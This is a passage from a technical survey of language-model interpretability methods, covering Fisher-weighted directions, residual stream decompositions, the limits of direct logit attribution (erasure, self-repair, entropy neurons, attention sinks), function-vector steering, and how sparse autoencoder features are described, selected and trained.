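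The Jacobian lens averages $J$ itself, so opposite effects on different prompts can cancel. $G$ contains $J$ twice, which makes every contribution positive, so these effects add up instead. The Jacobian lens is therefore better for finding directions with a consistent meaning, while the averaged $G$ is better for finding directions with a large effect of any kind.

$G$ as defined here covers only a single prediction. To include the effect on later tokens, one can compute the same expression for each later position, using the Jacobian from the changed hidden state to that position, and add the results. The sum measures how much the change alters the model's predictions along a fixed text, but not the effects that arise when the model writes a different word and continues from there.

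Picozzi also found that at the output layer, in standardized coordinates, the eigenvalues of the Fisher matrix fell roughly in inverse proportion to their rank from the 2nd to the 80th, so the 20th direction mattered about half as much as the 10th. Because the decline is gradual, there is no natural point at which to cut off the list.

The eigenvalues were also largely predictable from the individual tokens. Picozzi scored each token by its probability times the squared distance of its vector from the average, then sorted the scores. For ranks 8 to 32, the sorted scores were typically within a factor of 1.15 to 1.23 of the true eigenvalues in models from five families. So at a given position, the eigenvalues in a Fisher ranking mostly depend on which tokens are likely next and how far apart their vectors are. At the last layer, the ranking probably provides little information about how the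 model arrived at those tokens.

For steering, Picozzi looks for the change that achieves a target with the least disturbance to the rest of the output. This involves dividing by $G$, which requires a small additional term to handle directions where $G$ is close to zero. Using the identity matrix for that term reintroduces ordinary lengths and angles, and Picozzi found that the resulting direction again depends substantially on the coordinates. The direction stayed the same when the term changed along with the coordinates. Across several uses, including steering and knowledge editing, Fisher weighting reduced unintended changes by up to two orders of magnitude compared with ordinary geometry.

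### Anchoring a decomposition to the predicted token

Guda (2026), in *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams*, combines a direction from $W_U$ with ordinary PCA. The study covers eighteen models from six families, with 7 to 120 billion parameters. It splits each hidden state into four perpendicular parts:

$$h = h_P + h_D + h_S + h_F .$$

The first part, P, is the component along the token vector of the model's final top prediction. Every layer uses the same token vector. After removing P, Guda runs PCA on what remains across all prompts. The leading components form D, the next set forms S, and everything else is F. On prompts with one-word answers, D has about 4 dimensions, S has about 10, and F has thousands.

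Guda calls D and S "prediction-proximal" and F "prediction-distal", but only P uses the output. D, S and F rank directions by how much prompts differ along them, and D comes before S because it has more variance. The procedure does not measure how strongly any of them affects the logits. Guda acknowledges not checking whether D and S line up with the tokens competing with the top prediction, or whether a random anchor would give the same results as P.

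The anchor was nearly perpendicular to the main axes of variance. In the ten instruction-tuned models, the angle averaged 84° on one-word-answer prompts, 87° on open-ended ones and 86° on a mixed set. At the final layer it fell to 73°, 82° and 81°. Guda suggests that most of the variation lies away from the readout because this protects the prediction from interference.

The angles alone are weak evidence for that. In 4,096 dimensions, a random direction makes an angle of about 89° with any one axis and about 85° with the space spanned by 30 axes. Angles of 84° to 87° are therefore close to chance, and Guda reports no such baseline. The smaller angles at the final layer suggest some alignment with the main axes there. Either way, ordinary PCA will mostly miss the direction that decides the top token's logit.

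Guda then changed each part about an eighth of the way through the network and measured the KL divergence in the next-token prediction. One intervention halved the part. The other kept its length but scrambled its direction, by a random rotation for D and S and by shuffling coordinates and flipping signs for F. The averages over the ten instruction-tuned models, in nats, were:

| Part | How the method chooses it | Halved | Direction scrambled |
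|---|---|---|---|
| P | Predicted token's vector | 0.001 | 0.000 |
| D | Most variance after removing P | 0.010 | 0.052 |
| S | Next most variance | 0.005 | 0.038 |
| F | Everything else | 0.047 | 2.846 |

The zero for P is a control, since a single dimension leaves nothing to rotate. The 0.001 is more informative because it means that halving the component along the eventual answer's token vector hardly affects the answer at this depth, presumably because later layers write most of it. So a direction that fully determines a logit at the last layer can be almost irrelevant near the first layer.

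F has by far the largest effect, but it also contains nearly all the dimensions. Rotating D's four or so dimensions had about as much effect as halving all of F. Later layers also reversed some of the changes to the small parts. The rotation turned D by more than 90°, but in the seven models without mixture-of-experts layers, D was back within 2° of its original direction by the second-to-last layer.

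To prevent this repair, Guda rotated the parts at every step of text generation, about 70% of the way through the network. The prompts were 80 openings of stories and other texts. With D rotated, the output matched the original for an average of 1.2 tokens, and 42% of the classified outputs became a different kind of response, such as advice on writing a story instead of the story. With S rotated, the output matched for 5.6 tokens, and 9% changed in kind. Rotating the next set of components, taken from inside F, had a similar effect to rotating S: the output matched for 6.5 tokens, and 6.5% changed in kind. Rotating a random set of 12 dimensions left 67% of outputs essentially unchanged.

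These clear differences show that the leading components matter to behavior, but it is less clear that closeness to the prediction explains the differences. By construction, prompts differ more along D than along S, so rotating D may have a larger effect because it moves the hidden state further. The random control had the same number of dimensions as D, but Guda doesn't report matching the size of the change. Moving the hidden state equally far in each case would help separate the two explanations.

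The effect of rotating PCA directions also depends on which variance one ranks them by. Guda ran PCA on how F changes from one token to the next during generation, and rotating up to 64 of the leading directions made the output incoherent in 92% of cases. Rotating the 33 to 51 directions along which F varies most between prompts caused failure in only 9%. Both sets are PCA components of F, and neither uses the predicted token's vector. When Guda replaced F with its value from one token earlier, every output changed by the second token. This is less surprising, because F contains most of what the model has computed about the current token.

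### Four components of a preference-tuned model

A small share of variance can also account for most of a behavioral effect. In *Alignment Is Localized*, Chaudhury (2025) compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.2-1B, using 80 pairs of responses in which people had preferred one to the other. Chaudhury pasted the tuned model's hidden states into the base model, one layer at a time, and measured how much this increased the log probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one. Middle layers had the largest effect.

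At layer 9, Chaudhury then computed an SVD of the tuned model's hidden states and pasted in a version rebuilt from only the top four components. The average effect was 161.6, compared with 160.3 for the complete hidden states. According to the paper, the four components held about 15% of the total variance. If so, the other 85% contributed almost nothing to this preference.

But the paper's summary of the same experiment lists a "variance ratio" of 0.986 without explaining the difference. If the four components held 98.6% of the variance, it would be unsurprising that they reproduced the effect. The higher figure is plausible, because the first components of an SVD can capture the average hidden state and a few very large coordinates when the hidden states have not been centered. The result also comes from one pair of models and a small sample.

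Chaudhury's decomposition doesn't involve $W_U$, so it can't show whether weighting by the logits would have found the same four components. Its strength is that it tests them by intervention. Researchers could settle the question by ranking components by variance, logit-space variance and Fisher weight, rebuilding the hidden states from the same number of top components in each ranking, and comparing how much of the effect each set restores.

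## Finding what a direct projection onto the logits misses

Researchers often divide the credit for a prediction among the parts of a model by multiplying each part's output by $W_U$, a technique called direct logit attribution. Leaving out constant terms, it splits the logit of token $t$ into one term for the input token's embedding and one for the output $c_i$ of each attention head and feed-forward network at that position:

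$$z_t = \sum_i \frac{u_t^{\top}\,\Gamma\, c_i}{\sigma},$$

where $u_t$ is the token's row of $W_U$, $\Gamma$ holds the gains of the final normalization and $\sigma$ is the scale it divides by. Each term is one component's attribution. On the planet prompt, one would compare the terms for "red" and "blue". Suppose "red" leads by 3 logits and one head accounts for 2 of them. It is tempting to conclude that removing the head would cut the lead to 1.

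*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) shows that the attribution measures only the direct effect. Replacing $c_i$ with $\tilde c_i$ while holding $\sigma$ and every other component fixed changes the logit by $u_t^{\top}\Gamma(\tilde c_i - c_i)/\sigma$. With $\tilde c_i = 0$, this is the attribution with its sign reversed. Removing the head from a running model gives the total effect instead.

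Large direct effects can also cancel one another. In *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin (2026) found that across eighteen models, the contributions pushing away from the predicted token totaled a median of seven times the net contribution. For a net contribution of 1 logit, that means 8 logits for the token and 7 against it. Oskin needed 3,000 to 200,000 components to account for one prediction when counting them by the absolute size of their contributions, but only a few dozen when measuring against the net.

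An intervention supports the smaller count. A 12-layer model trained for the study still produced the same token when all but eight components (single neurons or single channels of an attention head) at the final position were set to zero. Keeping eight random components instead did not produce the token in any of 115 predictions. The computation at earlier positions stayed intact, so the eight components are only the part of the mechanism at the final position.

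### Components that later layers read

McGrath and colleagues found that the early layers of Chinchilla 7B, a DeepMind language model, had large total effects but almost no direct effects, as expected if later layers use their outputs. Multiplying an early layer's output by $W_U$ still ranks tokens, but the ranking may be unrelated to how the model uses that output.

In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) traced what later layers do with each output in transformers of one to four layers, trained on tasks such as sorting and copying. RASP is a programming language whose operations mirror those of a transformer. The researchers rewrote each model as a program with a separate variable for every path that information can take through the layers. They then deleted the paths that made little difference, and counted the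 remaining program as faithful if it matched the model's answers on at least 90% of inputs.

Their program for copying a list of distinct numbers shows how a direct projection goes wrong. Suppose the list is "14 23 6 9". An early head stores the preceding number at each position, so the position of 6 also holds 23. When the model has just written 23, a later head attends to the position that holds 23 as its preceding number and copies the 6 there to the output. The early head's output only determines where the later head attends, so the tokens $W_U$ assigns to it play no part in the prediction.

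Other components reach the logits only after a later head has copied and transformed their output. If $V$ is the matrix that the later head applies to what it copies, the right readout of an earlier output $m$ is $W_U V m$, while a direct projection computes $W_U m$. Huang and colleagues call interpretations based on the direct projection "illusory" in such cases and complain that many studies justify them only by how plausible the tokens look. If a component affects where a head attends, they replace the list of output tokens with a list of the input pairs that attract attention to each other.

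Their method worked on all eight algorithmic tasks and nine of the fourteen formal languages where a model could handle longer inputs than it had trained on. It failed on the other tasks and languages. It also requires replacing normalization with a fixed linear map, and it can misinterpret a path through two feed-forward networks when an attention head between them combines several positions.

Scaling up is difficult because the number of paths grows rapidly with model size. For one model with four layers of four heads, the full program had 16,201,616 lines before pruning cut it to three. The Jacobian lens avoids this problem by averaging over all paths, so it can't show which path matters.

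Oskin found a similar problem in the 12-layer model when measuring how strongly one component drives another. The correlation was −0.02 when Oskin scored the earlier component's output through $W_U$ and the later one's input in the coordinates of its own layer. Oskin found those coordinates by placing each candidate token at a fixed position in many texts and averaging what the layer received. Scoring both components in the later layer's coordinates raised the correlation to 0.28, and the links then beat a random control of the same size in 76% of cases. A correlation of 0.28 is modest, but it shows that finding no connection through $W_U$ is weak evidence that the components are unconnected.

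To check whether a component's output affects the logits mainly through later components, one can compare its direct effect with its total effect. If the total effect is much larger, path patching can locate the later component that uses the output, by passing the changed output to one later component at a time while the others receive the original. Projecting the output through that component's weights is then better justified than applying $W_U$ directly.

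### Components that later layers erase

A head can also have a large direct effect that never reaches the output because later layers subtract it. Elhage and colleagues speculated in 2021 that some components free up space in the residual stream by deleting what earlier ones wrote. Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found a clear case in GELU-4L, a four-layer model with a 512-dimensional residual stream. They tracked how much of a component's output $b$ remains in a later residual stream $a$ with the projection ratio:

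$$\mathrm{PR}(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\|b\|^2}.$$

A ratio of 1 means that the output is fully present, and 0 means that nothing is left along its direction. For one head in the first layer, the ratio stayed near 1 through the second layer and fell to 0.12 after the third layer's attention heads. Six of those eight heads wrote in the opposite direction and together removed a median of 90.7% of the early head's output. When the researchers subtracted the early head's output from what these six heads copy, the ratio stayed at 0.91, so the six heads were responding to the early head.

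Direct logit attribution lists the contributions of the early head and the erasing heads separately. Over the model's top two predictions at each position in 30 texts, the two sets of contributions had a correlation of −0.70, and the erasing heads canceled an average of 61% of what the early head appeared to add.

Janiak and colleagues then wrote prompts to expose the error. One was "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", which the model completes with "bottom". According to the attribution, the early head favored "bottom" over "top". But its attribution hardly changed when they replaced its input with unrelated text, so the head can't have been using the content of the prompt. The same replacement sharply changed the attributions of four other high-scoring heads. This test detects contributions that are the same for every text, but it can miss erasure. The projection ratio is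 also needed because a head could write something specific to the prompt and still have it erased.

That study covered a single head in a small model, but more recent evidence suggests that partial erasure is common. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared what each layer adds to the residual stream with what the next layer adds. In five of seven model families (Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2), adjacent layers tended to write in partly opposing directions, with an average cosine of about −0.2, but layers farther apart did not. The pattern was strongest in the first two-thirds of each network and was absent early in OLMo's training.

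The researchers tested causation by scaling up one layer's output. The next layer opposed it more strongly, roughly in proportion. They also used the Jacobian $J$ of the next layer to find out which directions it reverses. For a unit vector $v$, the amount that the layer writes back along $v$ in response to a small push is

$$v^{\top} J v = v^{\top}\,\tfrac{1}{2}\big(J + J^{\top}\big)\,v .$$

A value of −1 cancels the push, and a positive value reinforces it. The eigenvectors of the symmetric matrix on the right separate the directions a layer corrects from those it strengthens. For the fifty directions that carried the most of the previous layer's output, the values clustered around −1 and 0.5. In pairs of layers without the opposing pattern, they clustered around 0. So the next layer seems to remove some content completely and strengthen other content, instead of shrinking everything by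 the same fraction. But the fifty directions held only a little over 15% of the variance, and a value of −1 doesn't prove the information is gone, because the layer may write it again in another direction.

Patrawala and colleagues suggest that each layer produces candidates and the next layer removes the unsuitable ones, though they did not test this. If they are right, a logit-lens readout mixes lasting content with candidates that the next layer will remove. Newlines, numbers and dates had more corrections than ordinary words. In Llama 3.1 8B, a newline averaged 12.4 corrections across the network, compared with 7.6 for the word "sustainability". A token that appears in the readout at only one layer is therefore doubtful evidence, especially at a newline.

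GPT-2 and Phi did not show the pattern, but attribution could still mislead in those models. GELU-4L has a GPT-2-style design, and its erasing heads act two layers after the head they erase, so a comparison of adjacent layers would miss the erasure. The better check is to follow a component's projection ratio through all later layers. If the ratio collapses, one should add the erasing components' response to the component's own attribution before interpreting either.

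### Components that later layers replace

Ablating a component can understate its contribution because the rest of the model can compensate for the loss. McGrath and colleagues ablated each layer of Chinchilla 7B on 1,209 factual prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", by replacing the layer's output with its output on other prompts. In most cases, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. One would expect it to be at least as large, since ablation should also disrupt whatever depends on the layer. In the examples they show, ablating one attention layer caused a later one to contribute more, which they named the Hydra effect.

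At layer 23 of 32, the layer's direct effect explained 92% of the variance in how much later layers compensated. In the middle layers, compensation restored about 70% of the lost logit. An earlier hypothesis was that compensation came from dropout, which switches off random parts of a model during training, but this model was trained without it. Guda saw a similar recovery after part of the hidden state was rotated, when later layers turned it almost back to its original direction.

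Much of the compensation came from late feed-forward networks that normally lower the top token's logit. They lowered it less when the attention layer that promoted the token was removed. Ablation alone therefore makes it hard to distinguish erasure from replacement. Suppose a head adds 2 logits to "red", and removing the head changes nothing. A later network may have been subtracting those 2 logits and stopped when the head was gone, in which case the head contributed nothing to the answer. Or the 2 logits may have reached the output, and another head supplied them after the ablation, in which case the original head contributed fully. Recording every later component's attribution before and after the ablation can distinguish the two cases. A negative term that shrinks toward zero is erasure that has stopped, while a positive term that grows is a replacement.

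Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, studied the effect by ablating single heads on ordinary text. They define self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the head's direct effect. If a head directly contributes 0.5 to the logit and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. They found self-repair in several model families, but it was usually incomplete and very uneven. For some heads, the direct effect on a token's logit was a poor predictor of how ablation would change that logit, and sometimes the model did better without the head.

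Some of the repair needs no response from later heads or networks, because ablation also changes the final normalization. If the scale goes from $S$ to $S'$ and no later head or network responds, the logit changes by

$$\Delta z = \Big(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\Big)\, z + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta_{\text{direct}} .$$

Suppose the correct token's logit is 15, the head contributes 0.5, and removing the head makes the scale 2% smaller. The first term adds 0.30 and the second subtracts 0.51, so the logit falls by only 0.21, and the change in scale offsets more than half of the head's contribution. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalization offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they offer this only as a rough indication.

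Individual neurons can also account for a good deal of the repair. In a Llama-7B layer with 11,008 neurons, the neuron that compensated most made up for at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases tested. But different neurons compensated on different prompts. In Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the top ten on more than 16% of tokens, so there is no fixed list of repairing neurons to switch off in advance.

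The study recommends freezing the normalization scale during ablation and not replacing a head's output with zero, which tends to change the scale most. For one head in Pythia-160M, on the tokens where it contributed most, zero ablation shrank the scale every time, while substituting the head's output from other text shrank it 91% of the time. Path patching also helps because it limits which components can respond. Repair is usually partial, so an important head will normally still show some total effect over many prompts, but a null result on one prompt is weak evidence that a head is unimportant.

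### Neurons that act through the normalization scale

Freezing the scale is sensible when the change in scale is a side effect of ablation, but it gives the wrong answer for a component whose function is to change the scale. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) describes such components, called entropy neurons. They write into directions that $W_U$ maps to almost nothing, so their attribution to any token is close to zero. But they also make the residual stream longer, and the final normalization then shrinks all the logits together, as it did for the perpendicular vector in the four-token example. This makes the model less confident by evening out the probabilities, while the ranking of tokens hardly changes.

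The paper proposes a way to find candidates from the weights alone. Take the $k$ singular vectors of $W_U$ with the smallest singular values as the columns of a matrix $V_0$. For a neuron that writes along $w$, compute

$$\rho = \frac{\|V_0^{\top} w\|}{\|w\|}.$$

A value near 1 means the neuron writes almost entirely in directions where $W_U$ has little gain. In GPT-2, the neurons with the highest values had the largest effects through normalization. The paper also found entropy neurons in other model families. A random direction in $d$ dimensions gives a baseline for comparison of $\rho \approx \sqrt{k/d}$, or 0.125 for $k = 12$ and $d = 768$.

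A high $\rho$ only identifies a candidate, since the neuron might be writing information that a later layer uses. To test the candidate, one can ablate the neuron twice, once with the normalization scale frozen and once with it free to change. The difference between the two results is the effect through normalization. The measurement should include output entropy or KL divergence, because the top token will usually stay the same.

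### Dark signals and attention sinks

Directions that have little effect on the logits through $W_U$ can also control where attention goes. In each head, the attention weights must add up to 1, even when nothing in the text is worth copying. Many models put the spare weight on one position, usually the first token, called an attention sink. *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks* (2024) found that sinks depend on "dark signals", the parts of hidden states that lie along the singular vectors of $W_U$ with the smallest singular values.

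The paper divides these singular vectors into twenty bands, from the highest gain to the lowest, and removes bands from the hidden states of LLaMA-2 13B to see how much worse its predictions become. One family of filters keeps the first $k$ bands and the last one:

$$\Omega_k = [V_{1:k};\, V_{20}]\,[V_{1:k};\, V_{20}]^{\top}.$$

Keeping the last band should preserve the sinks, so the damage then reflects what the middle bands contribute. The paper also reports one test that filters only the first token's hidden state and another that swaps the filtered parts between texts at every position except the first. Together, these tests help separate the effects of the text's content from those of the sink mechanism.

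If a model fails after researchers compress its hidden states by keeping only the directions with the largest effect on the logits, the discarded directions may have held information about the answer, or the compression may only have disrupted the attention sinks. To help distinguish these explanations, one can repeat the experiment with the last band restored and compare how much attention the first token receives. If restoring that band repairs both the sink and the predictions, the original failure is weak evidence about where the model represents the answer.

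### Function vectors that steer but do not decode

A vector can change behavior through later layers without resembling the answer it produces. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) tested this with function vectors, which are meant to represent a task, such as "give the capital", rather than a particular answer. Nadaf averaged the hidden states at the last token of 15 prompts with worked examples and subtracted the average for 15 prompts without examples. Adding the difference to the hidden state of a new prompt without examples should make the model perform the task.

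The study covered twelve tasks: antonyms, synonyms, categories, capitals, Spanish translations, the colors of objects, past tenses, plurals, capitalization, first letters, reversed words and reversed sentiment. It used the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B-v0.3. Nadaf wrote eight prompt templates per task, tried eight steering strengths at different layers, and reported the best result. Steering worked well for past tenses (82–98%) and plurals (85–100%) but poorly for reversed words (3–39%). The vectors also worked on new phrasings. On the base Llama model, antonym vectors scored 74% both on the template they came from and on the other templates.

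Nadaf then applied the logit lens to the unsteered prompts and checked whether the answer's first token was among the top ten at any layer. Nadaf expected that steering would sometimes fail even though the lens could find the answer. With a threshold of 10% for both methods, this happened in only 3 of the 72 combinations of task and model. Steering succeeded and the lens failed in 10, both succeeded in 58, and both failed in one. Nadaf also states that steering matched or beat the lens on every task and model, which conflicts with those 3 cases.

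To check whether the lens failed only because the layers use different coordinates, Nadaf trained a version of the tuned lens. It closed 1 of 14 gaps, a count that doesn't match the 10 cases in the main comparison. A small neural network trained as a probe closed 5 of the 10. Three of the largest gaps looked like this:

| Model and task | Steering | Logit lens | Tuned lens | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
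| Llama-3.1-8B base, capitals | 88.0% | 5.6% | 5.6% | 39.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B instruct, first letters | 96.0% | 4.7% | 12.8% | 49.3% |
| Gemma-2-9B instruct, first letters | 100% | 8.1% | 8.1% | 91.2% |

Nadaf's tuned-lens check is weaker than a standard tuned lens. It only rescales and shifts each coordinate, and it learns to match the final hidden state, whereas a standard tuned lens uses a full matrix trained on the model's output distribution. Nadaf's version can't undo a rotation between layers, so it doesn't rule out the explanation it was meant to test.

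On object colors, the probe scored 82–88%, but an identical control probe trained on shuffled labels scored 88–99% because there are few colors to guess from, so Nadaf discarded those results. Where the probe beat its control, Nadaf concludes that the model encodes the answer nonlinearly. But Nadaf never tried an unrestricted linear probe, so the answer might be encoded linearly in directions that $W_U$ doesn't map to the logits.

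More seriously, some of the 10 gaps may come from the scoring, which was more lenient for steering than for the lens. Steering usually counted as a success if the answer appeared anywhere in the next five tokens, or the next three for first letters, where a single letter could easily turn up by chance. The lens had to find the answer's first token at one position. At the last layer, the logit lens is the model's own next-token prediction, so it can't miss an answer that the model is about to give. Yet when Nadaf applied the lens to the steered base Llama model, it found the capital in at most 7.8% of cases. If those readings included the last layer, either the model usually wrote something else before the capital, or the scoring used the wrong form of the word.

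Projecting the vectors gives stronger evidence. Nadaf multiplied them by $W_U$, and even vectors that steered with over 90% accuracy gave fragments such as "deo" and "aday". On average, between 0.3% and 3.5% of their top 50 tokens were a correct answer to any item in the task. This makes sense because a vector that has to work for every country can't point to both Paris and Tokyo. The most effective layers for steering were mostly early, while answers became readable only late, which left many layers to turn the task into an answer. In the Claude study, too, the model could still do some tasks after J-space content was removed.

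In the instruction-tuned version of Mistral, by contrast, steering raised the lens's accuracy on object colors from 1.2% to 91.8%. Nadaf suggests that the vectors write answers into readable directions in Mistral but redirect attention or feed-forward computation in Llama and Gemma. The scoring problem makes this contrast uncertain, but either way, an unreadable projection is no reason to discard a steering vector. The vector should be judged by comparing the model's output with and without it. The lens should then be applied to the steered hidden states at the position just before the answer appears, where its last-layer reading must match the model's output.

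## Choosing and training features by their effect on the output

The directions discussed so far came from the vocabulary, from the variance of hidden states or from averages over chosen prompts. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns to rewrite each hidden state as a sum of a few directions, drawn from a list of many thousands that it also learns. Researchers call each direction a feature, although *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) treats it only as a candidate for something the model really represents. In symbols,

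$$\hat h = b + \sum_i a_i\, d_i,$$

where $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, $b$ is a constant vector, and $a_i$ is the feature's activation, which is zero for most features on any given token.

Standard training optimizes $\hat h$ only to be close to $h$ and does not use the model's output. Researchers can use the output after training, when they describe or choose features, or during training itself.

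### Describing a feature by the tokens it promotes

The usual way to describe a feature, called MaxAct, is to collect the texts that activate it most and have a language model summarize what they share. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, compared this with two methods based on the output. VocabProj applies the logit lens to $d_i$, without intervening on the model, and lists the tokens with the highest and lowest scores. TokenChange intervenes by amplifying the feature while the model processes 32 random prompts, and lists the tokens whose logits change most on average. A language model then turns each list into a description.

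They gave every description two tests. For the input test, a language model read the description and wrote five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not. The description passed if the feature was more active on the first five. For the output test, the researchers amplified the feature while the model generated text, then did the same with two random features. A judge model had to pick the set of texts that matched the description, so guessing would succeed a third of the time. They adjusted the amplification to produce the same KL divergence for every feature, because otherwise a feature could stand out just because it was amplified more strongly.

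The study covered SAE features and single neurons in four models with up to 8 billion parameters. MaxAct generally did better on the input test, while the two output-based methods did better on the output test, often by wide margins. Combining all three beat any single method on both tests in nearly every case. One feature that shows why combining helps is active on texts about business competition and promotes words about war. It takes both facts to suggest that the feature helps produce phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war".

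Gur-Arieh and colleagues also compared the MaxAct and VocabProj descriptions of 100 Gemma-2 features by hand. The descriptions were similar for 41 features and not clearly related for 13. For the rest, either the two complemented each other or VocabProj gave a more general concept. All 100 features had descriptions that passed both tests, so disagreement is probably more common among features in general.

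Output-based descriptions can also help find inputs that activate "dead" features, which no text in the reference dataset activates. Gur-Arieh and colleagues built prompts from the tokens and descriptions that VocabProj and TokenChange gave for these features. The prompts activated 62% of the dead features in the residual stream, but only 9% of those in feed-forward layers. Most of the activated features responded to a prompt of just one token after the start-of-text marker. Hidden states that early in a text are unusual, so it would be useful to know how often random tokens also activate dead features.

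VocabProj did worse in early layers, as one would expect of the logit lens. Neither output-based method can describe a feature that has no natural expression in words, such as one that tracks position in the text.

### Choosing features to steer with

A good description of when a feature is active doesn't make the feature useful for steering. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, separate the two with a pair of scores. Both start from $\ell$, the 20 tokens that the logit lens ranks highest for the feature's direction. If $T$ is the set of tokens on which the feature is most active, the input score is the share of them that also appear in $\ell$:

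$$S_{\text{in}} = \frac{|T \cap \ell|}{|T|}.$$

The output score requires an intervention. The researchers amplify the feature on a neutral prompt, "In my experience,", and find the token of $\ell$ that ranks highest in the model's output. If its rank is $r$ and its probability is $p$, then

$$S_{\text{out}} = P_{\text{after}} - P_{\text{before}}, \qquad P = \Big(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\Big)\,p,$$

where $|V|$ is the size of the vocabulary. For a token near the top of the ranking, the factor in brackets is close to 1, so the score is roughly the probability that the amplification adds.

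In Gemma-2 2B, the top tokens of one layer 8 feature are various spellings of "primary". The feature is active on that word, with an input score of 0.82, but its output score is 0.000005. Amplifying it strongly made the model write "school school school", as if the previous word had been "primary". A layer 22 feature for "hair" has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and amplifying it moderately produced a coherent sentence about a girl's messy hair. More generally, features in the first half of the network tend to have high input scores and output scores near zero, while features in the last third tend to have the reverse. Features in between score low on both.

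When Arad and colleagues kept only features with output scores of at least 0.9, steered texts contained 1.1 to 1.4 of the expected tokens on average, compared with 0.5 to 0.6 before filtering. Keeping random sets of the same size made no significant difference. But the expected tokens were again those in $\ell$, so they used the same list to choose the features and to grade them.

AxBench, a benchmark for steering methods, gives a more independent test because a language model judges whether the text expresses the concept, reads fluently and follows the instruction. Arad and colleagues report a two- to threefold improvement on it, but they compare their filtered results with AxBench's published SAE scores, and their own unfiltered run also scored higher than those. Compared with that unfiltered run, keeping only features with output scores of at least 0.1 raised the average from 0.293 to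 0.546 at layer 20 of Gemma-2 9B and from 0.387 to 0.470 at layer 31. Prompting the model instead of steering it scored above 1.07.

Even the smaller gain needs careful interpretation, because AxBench pairs each concept with one SAE feature, so discarding a feature also drops its concept from the average. The published figures for competing methods cover all the concepts. The filtering result therefore shows that output scores predict which features will steer well, but filtering provides no way to steer toward a concept whose feature is discarded.

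Later work also selects features by their effect on the output. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found across several tasks that picking the features whose activations best track a behavior is suboptimal for steering. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) first ranks features by how much more often they are active on the task than on neutral text, then discards any whose amplification changes the output distribution by less than 0.01 in total. This filter keeps features with unexpected effects because it doesn't use $W_U$ to decide which tokens should change.

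### Does a feature have the same effect everywhere?

An output score from one neutral prompt is informative only if the feature acts similarly elsewhere. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, tested this at layer 12 of Gemma-2 2B. They removed one feature at a time from the SAE's reconstruction in up to 64 contexts where it was active, and recorded the change in all the logits. If $v_1, \dots, v_n$ are these changes scaled to length 1, their agreement is the average cosine between pairs:

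$$C = \frac{1}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i \neq k} v_i \cdot v_k .$$

A value near 1 means that the feature pushes the logits the same way every time.

Few features had one consistent direction of effect. Among features that help the model recall which country a city is in, only 5 of 7,715, 14 of 1,167 and 6 of 1,750 did, depending on the type of SAE. Between 14% and 36% had effects confined to a few directions. Among features that were active throughout tasks such as copying a word from earlier in the prompt, only 3 of 239 had a consistent direction (counting a feature once for each task and SAE). This makes sense, since copying "apple" has to raise different logits from copying "car".

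The inconsistent features still affected the model's performance. In one task, the model had to give the label that the prompt assigned to certain words. Removing nine of these features together cut accuracy from 100% to 18.4%, while removing nine other features with similar activity left it at 93.6% on average. A list of the tokens promoted by any of the first nine features would be a poor guide to what that feature does.

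Like PCA on the logits, this measure gives implausible tokens as much weight as probable ones, so it may exaggerate the inconsistency. Fisher weighting would test this. Layer 12 is also among the middle layers where Arad and colleagues found low output scores, so features nearer the output may be more consistent.

### Training features on the model's output

Choosing among existing features can't recover one that the SAE never learned. Standard training penalizes errors of the same size equally, whatever their direction, but Olmo, Wilson and colleagues (2024) found in *Features that Make a Difference* that the direction of a change to GPT-2's hidden state can alter its effect on the loss by up to three orders of magnitude. An SAE may therefore use much of its capacity on directions with little influence and miss weak signals that the model relies on.

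Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, therefore changed the training target. The standard loss penalizes the reconstruction error plus the total activation:

$$L_{\text{local}} = \|h - \hat h\|^2 + \phi \sum_i a_i .$$

Their end-to-end loss puts $\hat h$ into the model in place of $h$, runs the remaining layers, and penalizes the divergence between the new output distribution $\hat y$ and the original $y$:

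$$L_{\text{e2e}} = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\hat y\,\|\,y) + \phi \sum_i a_i .$$

The model's own weights stay fixed. With this loss, $\hat h$ may differ from $h$ in any way that doesn't affect the output. It may also produce the right output by using later layers in ways the model normally doesn't. A third loss, meant to remedy this, adds the reconstruction error at every later layer.

They compared three SAEs at layer 6 of GPT-2 small that harmed the model's predictions by similar amounts:

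| Training loss | Active features per token | Features in use overall | Increase in the model's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| End-to-end | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| End-to-end plus later layers | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

End-to-end training needed fewer than half as many active features for the same performance. But the hidden states in later layers were far from the originals, and two runs with different random seeds learned different features. Many sets of features can produce the same output, so the output alone doesn't determine which set the model uses. Adding the later layers' hidden states to the loss fixed most of this. The features became reproducible, and the hidden states in late layers were about as accurate as with ordinary training. Both end-to-end versions took 2 to 3.5 times as long as ordinary training.

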